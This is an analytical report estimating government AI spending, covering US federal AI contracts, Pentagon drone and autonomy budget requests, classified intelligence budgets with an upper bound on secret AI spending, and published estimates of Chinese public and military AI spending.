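*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts the AI that agencies buy by searching a database of federal contracts for descriptions that contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It is their third such study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, after those in 2022 and 2024. The last column of the table divides the obligated money by the length of each period.

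| Study | Period covered | Contracts | Obligated, $ million | Potential value, $ million | Obligated per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 – January 2022 | 472 | 261 | 355 | about 50 |
| 2024 | January 2022 – September 2023 | 489 | 675 | 4,600 | about 400 |
| 2026 | September 2023 – March 2026 | 1,743 | 7,200 | 91,800 | about 2,900 |

Denford and colleagues call the latest batch of contracts the 2026 budget, but it covers 30 months. The studies cover periods of different lengths, which also distorts the growth figures. Total obligated money rose by about 160% from the first study to the second and by 966% from the second to the third. Obligated money per year rose about eightfold and then sevenfold, so recent growth is no faster than earlier growth.

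The potential value is what the government would spend if it used its contracts in full. Many of these contracts set a ceiling, under which the agency places separately priced orders, and they make up most of the potential value. The government had obligated 74% of the potential value in the first study, 15% in the second and 8% in the third. The $91.8 billion is therefore a limit on possible future orders, and comparing it with a year of company capex would be a mistake.

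The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. Its share of the money already obligated could be quite different, because a few contracts with high ceilings can make up most of the potential total. One of the contract counts looks wrong, because the 2024 study attributes 657 contracts to the Pentagon but covers only 489 in all. The counts would be consistent if the 657 included the Pentagon's 254 contracts from the first study.

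A keyword search for "AI" both overcounts and misses AI spending. Suppose the Army signs a $300 million contract for office computing, and the description mentions AI once among a dozen features. The search would count all $300 million. It would miss a $300 million Air Force purchase of chips for training models if they were described as "accelerated servers". It also misses descriptions that mention only "machine learning" or "autonomy". Someone has to check the results by hand, because health agencies use "AI/AN" for American Indian and Alaska Native.

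The results seem to include little computing hardware. The professional services and information categories make up 98% of the spending, although many contracts have no category yet. Denford and colleagues say they can't work out how much federal money goes to building data centres.

The search also misses most civilian research, because agencies fund much of it through grants. The health department's contracts had a potential value of $138 million over the 30 months. NIH, part of that department, tagged about $1.26 billion of research as AI in fiscal 2025 alone.

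The two methods cover mostly different money, so an analyst might add NITRD's $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025 to the $2.9 billion a year in contracts, for a total of $7.1 billion. Some defence research contracts probably appear in both counts, so the combined figure lies between $4.2 billion and $7.1 billion. It would still leave out AI purchases that the keyword search missed and include the non-AI parts of contracts that it found.

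### Autonomy in the defence budget

In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time, with $13.4 billion. CDO Magazine (2025) called this a record investment in AI and autonomy, but most of the money was for vehicles. An official gave the breakdown in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*: $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software that lets these machines work together.

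These items add up to $13.2 billion. CDO Magazine also lists $200 million for AI and automation technologies, which would bring the sum to $13.4 billion, but rounding could also explain the gap.

Some of the drones may involve little AI, since the category includes aircraft that a person can fly remotely from the ground. The Navy's $5.3 billion share includes three MQ-25s, uncrewed planes that refuel other aircraft. The $13.4 billion total includes the cost of an aircraft's engines, airframe and sensors, whatever software it runs.

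It is hard to establish how much of this money Congress granted. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the terms "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" in 62 procurement documents and 286 others. Congress decides on these budget lines individually, so finding the enacted total would mean tracing all 348 through the final appropriation act.

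The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), put it at $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). The article compares this with the previous year's $13.4 billion, but the two sums cover different things. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

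| Drone programme, $ billion | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and signalling demand to industry | 16.9 |
| Defences against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 |
| Software and controls for drones working together | 4.5 |
| Staff, training and upkeep | 4.3 |
| Total | 53.6 |

The logistics money would pay for leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport. The defences would protect more than 250 sites. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $3.1 billion for defences against drones separately from the $13.4 billion, so it is fairer to compare $16.5 billion with $53.6 billion. That comparison still leaves out drone programmes elsewhere in the 2027 request.

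The drone programme also shows that budget titles can be misleading. The whole $53.6 billion is in a single RDT&E line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, though it would buy drones, lease sites and pay for training. An analyst who counts all RDT&E as research would include this line, which is more than 12 times NITRD's total for federal AI research. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's request slightly higher, at $54.6 billion, and its fiscal 2026 budget at $225.9 million.

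Bloomberg Government's $75 billion for drones and defences against them may count some money twice. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports $20.6 billion for defences against drones, of which $14.4 billion is part of the $53.6 billion programme. Adding $20.6 billion to the $54.6 billion gives about $75 billion but counts the $14.4 billion twice. The Pentagon may have reached its total differently, since the comptroller described a separate $21 billion that also included munitions and advanced aircraft.

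### Sorting the defence requests by purpose

The Pentagon also requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The rest includes money for Maven, which analyses intelligence data and helps find targets, and the Joint Fires Network, which helps different forces coordinate attacks. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a news digest on government contracting, cites a request for more than $2 billion for command software licences and engineering support.

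The Department of War's overview includes two smaller AI requests: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for projects to speed up the department's use of AI. Those projects would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

The table lists both years' requests by purpose, on the assumption that the $58.5 billion includes the software licences and the two smaller AI items and doesn't overlap with the drone programme.

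| $ billion | FY2026 requested | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and their support | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Defences against drones | separate request | 14.4 |
| Software, largely from companies | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| AI research and development projects | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Computing | 0 | 46.0 |
| Other AI and joint command systems | not included | 7.6 |
| Total | 13.4 | 112.1 |

About 90% of the $13.4 billion fiscal 2026 request was for vehicles. The $1.2 billion for software could pay for advanced AI, but it was meant to help drones navigate and work together, not to train a general-purpose model. Only the $200 million for AI and automation technologies, 1.5% of the total, might pay for something like frontier AI development. The breakdown contains no money for large-scale computing, the main cost of training frontier models, although the Pentagon may have requested it elsewhere in its budget.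 The $13.4 billion is therefore a poor measure of the Pentagon's effort to build such models.

In the fiscal 2027 request, computing is the only large item that resembles frontier AI spending. Most of the software money would help the Pentagon control drones and forces, and the $500 million for AI projects would mainly fund the use of AI in existing work. The secret $2.4 billion could include model development, but it is only 2% of the total.

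The two largest items are the $53.6 billion drone programme, which the Pentagon describes as a multi-year investment, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which MeriTalk describes the same way. Comparing either with one year of company capital spending would overstate the government's annual spending.

Both items also depend on reconciliation, as do the two smaller AI items. Together they come to $102.5 billion, or 91% of the $112.1 billion. If Congress passed only the regular defence appropriation, at most about $10 billion of the requests in the table would remain, including none of the $46 billion for computing.

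## Estimating what is hidden in secret budgets

Congress also funds classified programmes without publishing what they buy. In fiscal 2026 these programmes received between $109 billion and $175 billion, and no public document gives the share for AI. Outsiders can narrow the range with published totals, gaps in the budget tables, money that passes through the Air Force, leaks, and the physical traces of large computing sites. This evidence supports a rough ceiling of $13 billion for secret AI spending that year, though the true figure could be a tenth of that.

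### The published totals

The US intelligence budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for work, such as satellite imagery, that serves the president or several departments. It covers the whole CIA and the strategic work of Pentagon agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence for the armed forces' own needs.

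By law, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must publish the total requested for the National Intelligence Program and, within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, the total Congress appropriated. No law requires the Pentagon to publish the total for the Military Intelligence Program, but it has released one for every year since 2007.

The fiscal 2026 figures came out at the end of October 2026. Congress had appropriated $78.1 billion for the NIP, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and $30.9 billion for the MIP, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The table's figures for earlier years come from ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

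| $ billion | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated | Total appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| FY2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| FY2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| FY2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| FY2027 | 81.9 | – | 50.0 | – | – |

Budget requests have been a fairly good guide to what Congress grants. Since fiscal 2012, the NIP appropriation has been within 7% of the request each year. The MIP appropriation has been within about 8%, except in fiscal 2014, when Congress granted 19% more than the Pentagon requested.

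The MIP request for fiscal 2027 is $50 billion, 62% above the previous year's appropriation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* explains the sum only as "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War". The $19 billion increase may not all be new activity. Some programmes draw on both intelligence budgets, and the Pentagon could have relabelled ordinary military work as intelligence. The money doesn't seem to have come out of the NIP, whose request stayed at $81.9 billion.

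The fiscal 2026 totals may also exclude supplemental funding. ODNI stated that its figures for the two previous years included it, but ExecutiveGov notes that the latest release contains no such statement. The reconciliation law of 2025 put $5.5 billion into the Pentagon's classified research for fiscal 2026. If part of that money went to intelligence and the published totals exclude it, those totals are a few billion dollars too low.

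### Subtracting the named programmes

The Pentagon lists its programmes line by line in two tables, the R-1 for research and development and the P-1 for procurement. An analyst can add up the named lines and subtract the sum from the published total. The remainder pays for programmes without a public name.

The Pentagon now publishes much of the information needed for these estimates. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists unnamed research under the heading "Classified Programs". The Air Force requested $41.0 billion for fiscal 2027 for its largest research category, operational system development. Named lines for bombers, fighters, radios and other systems account for $11.9 billion, and a single classified line accounts for the other $29.1 billion.

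| Classified research, $ billion | FY2026 | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Space Force | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Army | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Navy and defence-wide agencies | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Total | 37.2 | 58.7 |

The total would rise by 58% in one year, and the Air Force and Space Force account for 95% of the increase. AI could explain some of it, but classified budgets also grew quickly long before frontier models existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom* cites a count by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, showing that the secret research and procurement funding requested for fiscal 2010 was more than double the 1995 level in real terms.

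In that request, 43% of the Air Force's research money was classified. For fiscal 2027, the share is 40% for the Air Force and Space Force together, up from 34% the year before. The latest increase therefore returns the classified share to roughly its 2010 level.

Classified procurement is harder to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the Air Force's total classified funding at $57.0 billion for fiscal 2027. Subtracting the $29.1 billion for research leaves $27.9 billion, most of it presumably for procurement.

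The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists a $33.6 billion Air Force request for "other base maintenance and support equipment", which likely includes this money. The Army requested $12.7 billion for its whole "other procurement" account, so base equipment alone can hardly explain the Air Force's figure.

Subtraction misses secret work that has a public name. The best example is a $2.4 billion request called "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The Department of War says only that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities". The request is in a named research line, Multi-Domain Joint Operations, in the budget category for prototypes. All of it is mandatory money, but the R-1 lists no mandatory money under "Classified Programs" for fiscal 2027, so an analyst who counted only the classified lines would miss the one secret item with AI in its title.

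Other budget lines have names too vague to show much about what the money would buy. The Space Force's procurement request, for example, includes $2.0 billion for "Special Space Activities", up from $0.7 billion. An estimate made by subtraction still includes this money in open spending because the line has a name.

The method works worst for operation and maintenance, the budget title that covers rented computing. The published tables for this title list only broad groups of activities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's statement on the fiscal 2026 defence act. The Pentagon's public request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure consists entirely of procurement and operating money. A secret programme funded the same way would not appear in the R-1, the Pentagon's research budget table.

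### Money that passes through the Air Force

For more than six decades, the Air Force's budget has included money for secret programmes at other agencies. The Air Force never spends this money, which budget analysts call the pass-through. The department's request for fiscal 2027 totals $391.1 billion, including $52.3 billion of pass-through.

| $ billion | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
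| Pass-through | 45.2 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Classified, Air Force | 45.0 | 48.0 | 57.0 |
| Classified, Space Force | 5.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Classified, both services | 50.4 | 54.6 | 74.3 |

The table uses figures from the tables in Air & Space Forces Magazine's article. The article's text puts the combined growth in the Air Force and Space Force classified budgets at "nearly $9 billion", but its tables show an increase of $19.8 billion. The smaller figure matches the Air Force's increase alone, so the text probably left out the Space Force, whose classified budget would grow by $10.8 billion.

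The Space Force figure is incomplete. It exactly matches the service's classified research in the R-1, so it excludes procurement, including any secret satellites or ground equipment.

The magazine's figures don't establish how much of the pass-through is already in the classified lines. In fiscal 2025 and 2026 the pass-through and the Air Force's classified total differed by less than 1%. The simplest explanation is that they are largely the same money, but the match could be a coincidence, since the Air Force has secret programmes of its own and some of the pass-through could be in named lines.

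If the two sums are the same money, the Air Force would keep only about $5 billion of its $57.0 billion in classified funding in fiscal 2027, and the other $52.3 billion would go to other agencies, mainly for intelligence. An estimate of the Air Force's secret AI spending should then start from that $5 billion plus the Space Force's $17.3 billion.

The magazine's publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, has an interest here. It wants Congress to list the pass-through separately because the money makes the Air Force look richer than it is.

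### Why the totals can't be added

The five large figures available for the secret budget in fiscal 2027 add up to $317 billion. This is nearly twice a reasonable estimate, because much of the same money appears in several of the figures.

| FY2027 requests, $ billion | Published figure | New money it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NIP | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| MIP | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Air Force pass-through | 52.3 | 0 |
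| Classified lines, Air Force and Space Force | 74.3 | 22.0 |
| Classified research, whole Pentagon | 58.7 | 12.2 |
| Total | 317.2 | 166.1 |

The last column assumes that the whole pass-through is intelligence money in the Air Force's classified lines. The pass-through is then already counted in the NIP and MIP, and only $22.0 billion of the two services' classified money is additional. The same two services account for $46.4 billion of the $58.7 billion for classified research, which leaves $12.2 billion outside them. The column also assumes that these two remainders, about $34 billion in total, pay for secret weapons and other work outside the intelligence budget.

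The total depends heavily on these assumptions. It falls to $132 billion if the $34 billion is also intelligence money, and rises to about $218 billion if none of the classified lines contain intelligence money. The same calculation for fiscal 2026, using the amounts Congress granted, gives $126 billion, with a range of $109 billion to $175 billion.

Adding the intelligence budget to the defence budget is a similar error. The MIP and the pass-through total $102 billion, or 78% of the $131.9 billion requested for intelligence, and both are already part of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request, so roughly $100 billion would be counted twice. Of the four largest hyperscalers, only Amazon and Microsoft spent more than that on capex in 2025.

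### What the 2013 leak can still tell

In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of a secret summary of the intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* lists the document among its budget records. The summary put the NIP request for fiscal 2013 at $52.6 billion, the same figure ODNI has published for that year.

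Barton Gellman and Greg Miller reported in the newspaper the requests of individual agencies, which the government still keeps secret. The table shows the three largest requests and applies their shares to the latest NIP request. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs spy satellites.

| Agency | FY2013 request, $ billion | Share | Same share of FY2027 request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
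| CIA | 14.7 | 28% | 22.9 |
| National Security Agency | 10.8 | 21% | 16.8 |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 10.3 | 20% | 16.0 |
| All others | 16.8 | 32% | 26.2 |
| Total | 52.6 | 100% | 81.9 |

The last column is an order-of-magnitude guess. If the NSA's share has changed by five percentage points in 14 years, the estimate of its budget is off by $4 billion.

The published totals show how unstable such shares can be. The MIP made up 27% of all intelligence money requested for fiscal 2013, 22% for fiscal 2014 and 38% for fiscal 2027. An analyst who applied the 2013 share to the latest NIP request would estimate the MIP at about $30 billion, $20 billion below the real figure.

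The 2013 breakdown by purpose is probably even more out of date. About a third of the money was for counterterrorism, the main priority of the decade after the attacks of September 2001. The published breakdown had no heading for AI, and there were no frontier models for agencies to buy or train. Analysts can use the leak to make a rough estimate of the NSA's total budget, but not of its spending on AI.

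No later leak has updated these shares. The Federation of American Scientists lists redacted budget books that agencies have released, but the newest cover fiscal 2016. Accidental disclosures are also rare, though in 1994 a congressional committee mistakenly published the intelligence totals for the following year.

### Traces outside the budget

A large computing cluster needs chips, electricity, buildings and specialists, all of which can leave evidence that a budget office doesn't control. Analysts can use this evidence more reliably to rule out a very large programme than to find a small one.

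Chip sales are the least useful trace of secret spending. A manufacturer reports its revenue, but it doesn't have to name an intelligence agency as a customer, and a contractor can buy the chips on the agency's behalf. Analysts can't find the purchase by subtracting other buyers' spending from the total either, because the two counts of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex differ by $51 billion, which is enough to hide an extra $8 billion of servers. A secret cluster could also be part of the 29% of the world's AI computing power that the five largest hyperscalers don't own.

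Buildings and power connections are harder to hide. Satellite photographs show new halls, cooling equipment and substations, but they don't show who uses the buildings. Utilities also often need permits to expand. A 250-megawatt site would have added only about half a percent to US data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Such a site might not need a large public power connection if it were on a military base with its own generators.

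Construction budgets are another check. The Pentagon's mandatory request for fiscal 2027 listed a single radar site at $217 million. Data-centre buildings worth billions of dollars would stand out there, unless the money came from a classified line or a company owned the buildings.

An intelligence agency that rented servers from a cloud company would leave few of these traces. The cost of the servers would appear in the company's capex, and the site would look like any other commercial data centre. Public contract databases wouldn't show the rental, because they leave out classified contracts.

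Hiring might reveal more about what a programme does. Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them have public careers. If dozens of them left the main labs for employers they couldn't name, their former colleagues would probably notice. A lack of unusual hiring would therefore be evidence against a secret frontier lab, but not against secret use of AI, because an agency needs far fewer such people to adapt a commercial model for secret work.

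### An upper bound for secret AI spending

The calculation starts from the estimate of $126 billion for all classified programmes in fiscal 2026 and applies several assumed shares for AI. It converts each sum into data-centre capacity using an illustrative round figure of $50 billion to build and equip a gigawatt, and an assumed 65% share of the money for servers and networking, as at Alphabet. At $40 billion per gigawatt, each site would have a quarter more capacity.

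| AI share | FY2026, $ billion | Servers and networking, $ billion | Power of the site, megawatts | FY2027 request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 4.1 | 130 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 8.2 | 250 | 16.6 |
| 25% | 31.6 | 20.6 | 630 | 41.5 |

If 1% of secret budgets went to AI, an agency could put a 25-megawatt cluster in buildings it already has, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. That share looks modest compared with what the open budget suggests. Research that the Pentagon and DARPA tagged as AI made up 0.6% of the Pentagon's research and development money in fiscal 2025, and the share at intelligence agencies is probably higher because they sort far more data than most of the armed forces.

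Five percent of the secret budget would pay for a 130-megawatt site, which would be visible from above but easy to mistake for a commercial one. Neither the budget figures nor the physical traces rule out spending at this level. Four years at this rate would pay for nearly half a gigawatt.

**At 10%**, the budget becomes a tighter constraint than the physical traces. Counted the same way, all classified funding grew by about $8.6 billion between fiscal 2025 and 2026. A new programme of $12.6 billion would have needed the whole increase plus another $4 billion from satellites, staff or secret weapons. An older programme could have grown to this size gradually. For comparison, the National Science Foundation, which exists to fund research, spends about 10% of its budget on AI.

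At 25%, secret AI would have cost $31.6 billion in fiscal 2026, more than the whole Military Intelligence Program (MIP) that year and more than Meta's capex in 2023. The Pentagon's computing budget is also evidence against a programme that large. The department requested just over $66 billion for all its information technology in fiscal 2026, including classified work, according to GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025). Secret AI would have accounted for nearly half of that. The comparison isn't exact, because the CIA's computing and some other intelligence systems may fall outside the Pentagon's figure.

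The Pentagon's description of its computing is further evidence against a secret programme of this size. In its request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure, the Department of War complains of "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of AI chips that offices bought as they needed them. The department would have less reason to complain if it had a secret 630-megawatt site, although the officials who wrote the public request might not know of such a site or be free to mention it.

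A reasonable ceiling is therefore 10% of the classified total, or about $13 billion for fiscal 2026. If the classified total was $175 billion, the ceiling rises to $17.5 billion. Even that is only about 3% of what the four largest hyperscalers are likely to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. A secret programme could still be large enough to matter, because an intelligence agency would have few users to serve.

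For fiscal 2027 the ceiling would be $16.6 billion if Congress granted the requests in full. The $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence would be additional, since it isn't in the classified lines and may not be part of the intelligence totals. If all $2.4 billion went to a data centre, it would pay for less than 50 megawatts. The Pentagon listed the item under prototypes, so a data centre is probably not its main purpose.

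### What stays hidden

None of these methods can distinguish training a model from using one. Suppose an agency spends $3 billion on chips to search satellite images with a model it bought from a company. The budget line, the building and the electricity bill would look the same if the agency were training a frontier model of its own. Only the staff, the software or the model itself would show the difference.

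AI spending can also be part of a larger programme. If a satellite programme costs $5 billion and $400 million of that is for image-recognition software, even a complete list of secret programmes might show only the satellite. Officials would have to decide what counts as AI, as the civilian agencies do for NITRD, and outsiders couldn't check their decision.

After Congress grants the money, the chief financial officers of the two intelligence programmes manage transfers between activities during the year, and mid-year reviews can redirect funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. A transfer from satellites to computing within the National Intelligence Program would not change the published total.

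The intelligence committees of the House and Senate receive classified books that justify each NIP programme, but they can't share them. *Senate Report 119-51* notes that secrecy rules prevent the Senate committee from disclosing more than the total and a few unclassified sums. An inspector under an international agreement would need similar access, or some way to examine the computing sites directly.

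A state could also obtain a frontier model without a large secret budget. If a government ordered a lab to hand over a trained model, or a spy agency stole one, the training cost would remain in the company's accounts. The state would pay only to run the model, and for a few thousand users that could cost too little to stand out in any of these figures.

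## Estimating Chinese public and military AI spending

The Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI. Outside estimates for a single year range from $138 million, for 2018, to $56 billion, for 2025. Most of the gap comes from what each estimate counts, though spending also grew over those seven years. The low figure covers research grants that fit the American definition of AI research, while the high one covers investment, mostly in data centres and energy. For 2025, plausible ranges are $3 billion to $25 billion for research and $16 billion to $59 billion for infrastructure.

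### Who pays

Several Chinese ministries fund AI research, and provinces and cities run their own programmes. State-owned telecom companies build data centres. State-backed investment funds, known as guidance funds, take stakes in companies in favoured industries. Banks also lend to small and medium-sized technology firms, and these loans reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The firms have to repay the loans, so they aren't government spending in the way a US outlay is.

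State companies are the hardest to classify because they seek profits but also carry out government policy. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found no workable way to decide how much of a state company's AI spending to attribute to the government, so they treated all Chinese companies as businesses. An analyst who counts China Mobile's AI spending as government spending will get a much higher total from the same data.

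Local announcements cause further confusion. The city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and American commentators compared federal AI research spending unfavourably with it. Colvin and colleagues object that the $15 billion doesn't appear to be annual spending, research funding, central government money or money that has been paid out.

### The 2018 estimate

The most detailed public estimate of Chinese public spending on AI research is *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Acharya and Arnold multiplied the finance ministry's 2018 totals for research spending by the AI share of grant programmes whose projects they could inspect.

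The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of central and local spending on science and technology, of which it labelled 64.9 billion as basic research and 371.8 billion as applied research and development. To estimate AI's share of basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search linked 3.1% of the grant money to AI. The foundation's own statistics for its main programme gave 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% for AI and automation together. Acharya and Arnold settled on a range of 1% to 3%.

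For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which invite proposals for specific projects. The calls covered 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 met a strict test that required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, and 85 met a broader test that also included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls didn't give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. By this method, AI received 3% of the money under the strict test and 13% under the broader one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware.

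The military estimate is much weaker. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion yuan that it didn't assign to any published line. Earlier researchers had presumed that such money was at least partly military and that about 60% of it went to research. Acharya and Arnold used the whole sum as an upper limit, which gives about 185 billion yuan of defence research, and assumed that 1% to 10% of that research was on AI.

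| 2018 | Total, billion yuan | Assumed AI share | AI research, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence research | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | up to 622 | – | 13.5–57.5 |

Acharya and Arnold used an exchange rate of 6.9 yuan per dollar, which puts the total at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They ask readers to take only the order of magnitude from this estimate, which is a few billion dollars and at most about $10 billion.

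The estimate was useful mainly for ruling out much higher figures. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, predicted that spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson didn't specify government money or research, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's AI research budget. Even $20 billion of Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 would have required 22% of all the research money in the table, more than twice the highest share that Acharya and Arnold considered plausible.

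Their lower limit is less secure. Colvin and colleagues checked the same grant programmes with the definition US agencies use in their reports to NITRD, and counted only projects whose main subject was AI. They found that AI made up 1% of the science foundation's grants and 0.7% of the National Key R&D Programs. Those shares of the two civilian totals in the table come to about 3.3 billion yuan, or less than $500 million, compared with Acharya and Arnold's civilian minimum of $1.7 billion.

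Colvin and colleagues reject that kind of extrapolation. The two grant programmes made up only about 10% of China's non-defence research spending, and analysts had chosen them partly because they were known to fund AI. Their own figure of $138 million covers only the projects they could identify, including $82 million from a group of large national projects. It also leaves out AI work within projects on other subjects, which the full US total includes. For both reasons, comparing the two figures would understate China's spending relative to that of the US.

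### What has changed since 2018

China's science budget has grown by about half. The 2025 budget allocated 1.24 trillion yuan to science and technology, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. If AI research received the same share of this budget as in the 2018 estimate, it would get 20 to 86 billion yuan.

The AI share has probably risen too. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan for 2026–2030, up from six in the previous plan. Mentions don't measure spending, but it wouldn't be surprising if the share had doubled since 2018. That would raise the upper limit to about 171 billion yuan, or $25 billion. The 2018 finding that China wasn't spending tens of billions of dollars on AI research therefore can't be assumed to still hold.

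The method also works less well for current spending. Grants were a reasonable guide when most public AI money went to researchers and their projects. But a government that pays for data centres, or buys computing time for companies and universities, may record little of that money as research.

### What the armed forces buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contracts, and CSET used them in a 2021 study to estimate military AI spending. CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, or 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. It concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment.

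The percentage depends on the denominator. The study drew on more than 66,000 procurement records, and 343 is only 0.5% of those. The 1.9% figure corresponds to the roughly 18,300 contracts that the South China Morning Post mentions in its report on the study.

Getting from 1.9% of contracts to $1.6 billion requires several assumptions. The two figures are consistent if equipment purchases totaled about $84 billion a year and AI received 1.9% of that money. But AI's share of contracts equals its share of money only if AI contracts are as large as the average contract. If they were half as large, the result would be $0.8 billion. The estimate also depends on secret purchases containing at least as much AI as public ones, and on the eight months, which fell in the first year of the pandemic, being typical. CSET calls its figure a floor, but it could be too high if AI contracts are smaller than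 average.

The study estimated that Chinese military investment in AI was roughly equal to that of the United States. CSET later compared contracts from the same months across seven military uses of AI, such as reconnaissance and autonomous vehicles. It found 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones, and described the two militaries' attention to these uses as comparable. Neither the number of contracts nor their similar subjects show that the two militaries spent similar amounts.

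A newer dataset shows how little money is visible in public notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a stated value total $535.5 million. Their average value, about $256,000, is far too little to pay for a cluster that could train a frontier model.

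If the other 767 contracts were of average size, the total would be about $730 million. The dataset is missing some contracts from the first four months of 2023, so the yearly rate is between $370 million and $440 million. That is about a quarter of the 2021 floor, but it doesn't mean that spending fell, because the 2021 figure is an estimate of all military AI purchases and the newer one includes only those the PLA announced.

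The dataset is more reliable for comparisons over time. The value of contracts from May to December rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million in 2023 to $183.2 million in 2024. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%.

Their definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality systems, logistics software and smart manufacturing, so some of the money has little to do with advanced models. But the dataset excludes all classified documents, and the PLA would probably not announce a contract for a large training cluster. The notices are therefore good evidence of what ordinary units buy, but weak evidence about the largest programmes.

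### Guidance funds

Some of the largest figures for Chinese state support come from guidance funds. A central or local government pledges part of a fund's capital and seeks the rest from private investors, state companies and institutions. The fund then buys stakes in companies over several years. Its announced size is a target for the total capital raised from all these sources, and many funds miss it.

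Acharya and Arnold identified 48 guidance funds with a plausible interest in AI and combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. But public reports suggested that guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets.

| Guidance funds in 2018 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Announced targets of 48 funds | 628 |
| Capital raised, if a third of the target | 209 |
| Invested during the year, at a fast rate of about 20% | about 40 |
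| Invested in AI companies | 2–8 |

Even on generous assumptions, these funds put only about 1% of their announced size into AI in a year. Colvin and colleagues reached a similar upper limit of $6 billion. Some of that money came from private investors, and the companies that received it probably spent only a fraction of it on research.

By the end of 2024, the funds had grown to 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Excluding funds for public-private infrastructure projects, the total was 6.44 trillion yuan, compared with a target of 10.39 trillion. Committed capital is the amount investors have registered, which can be more than they have paid in.

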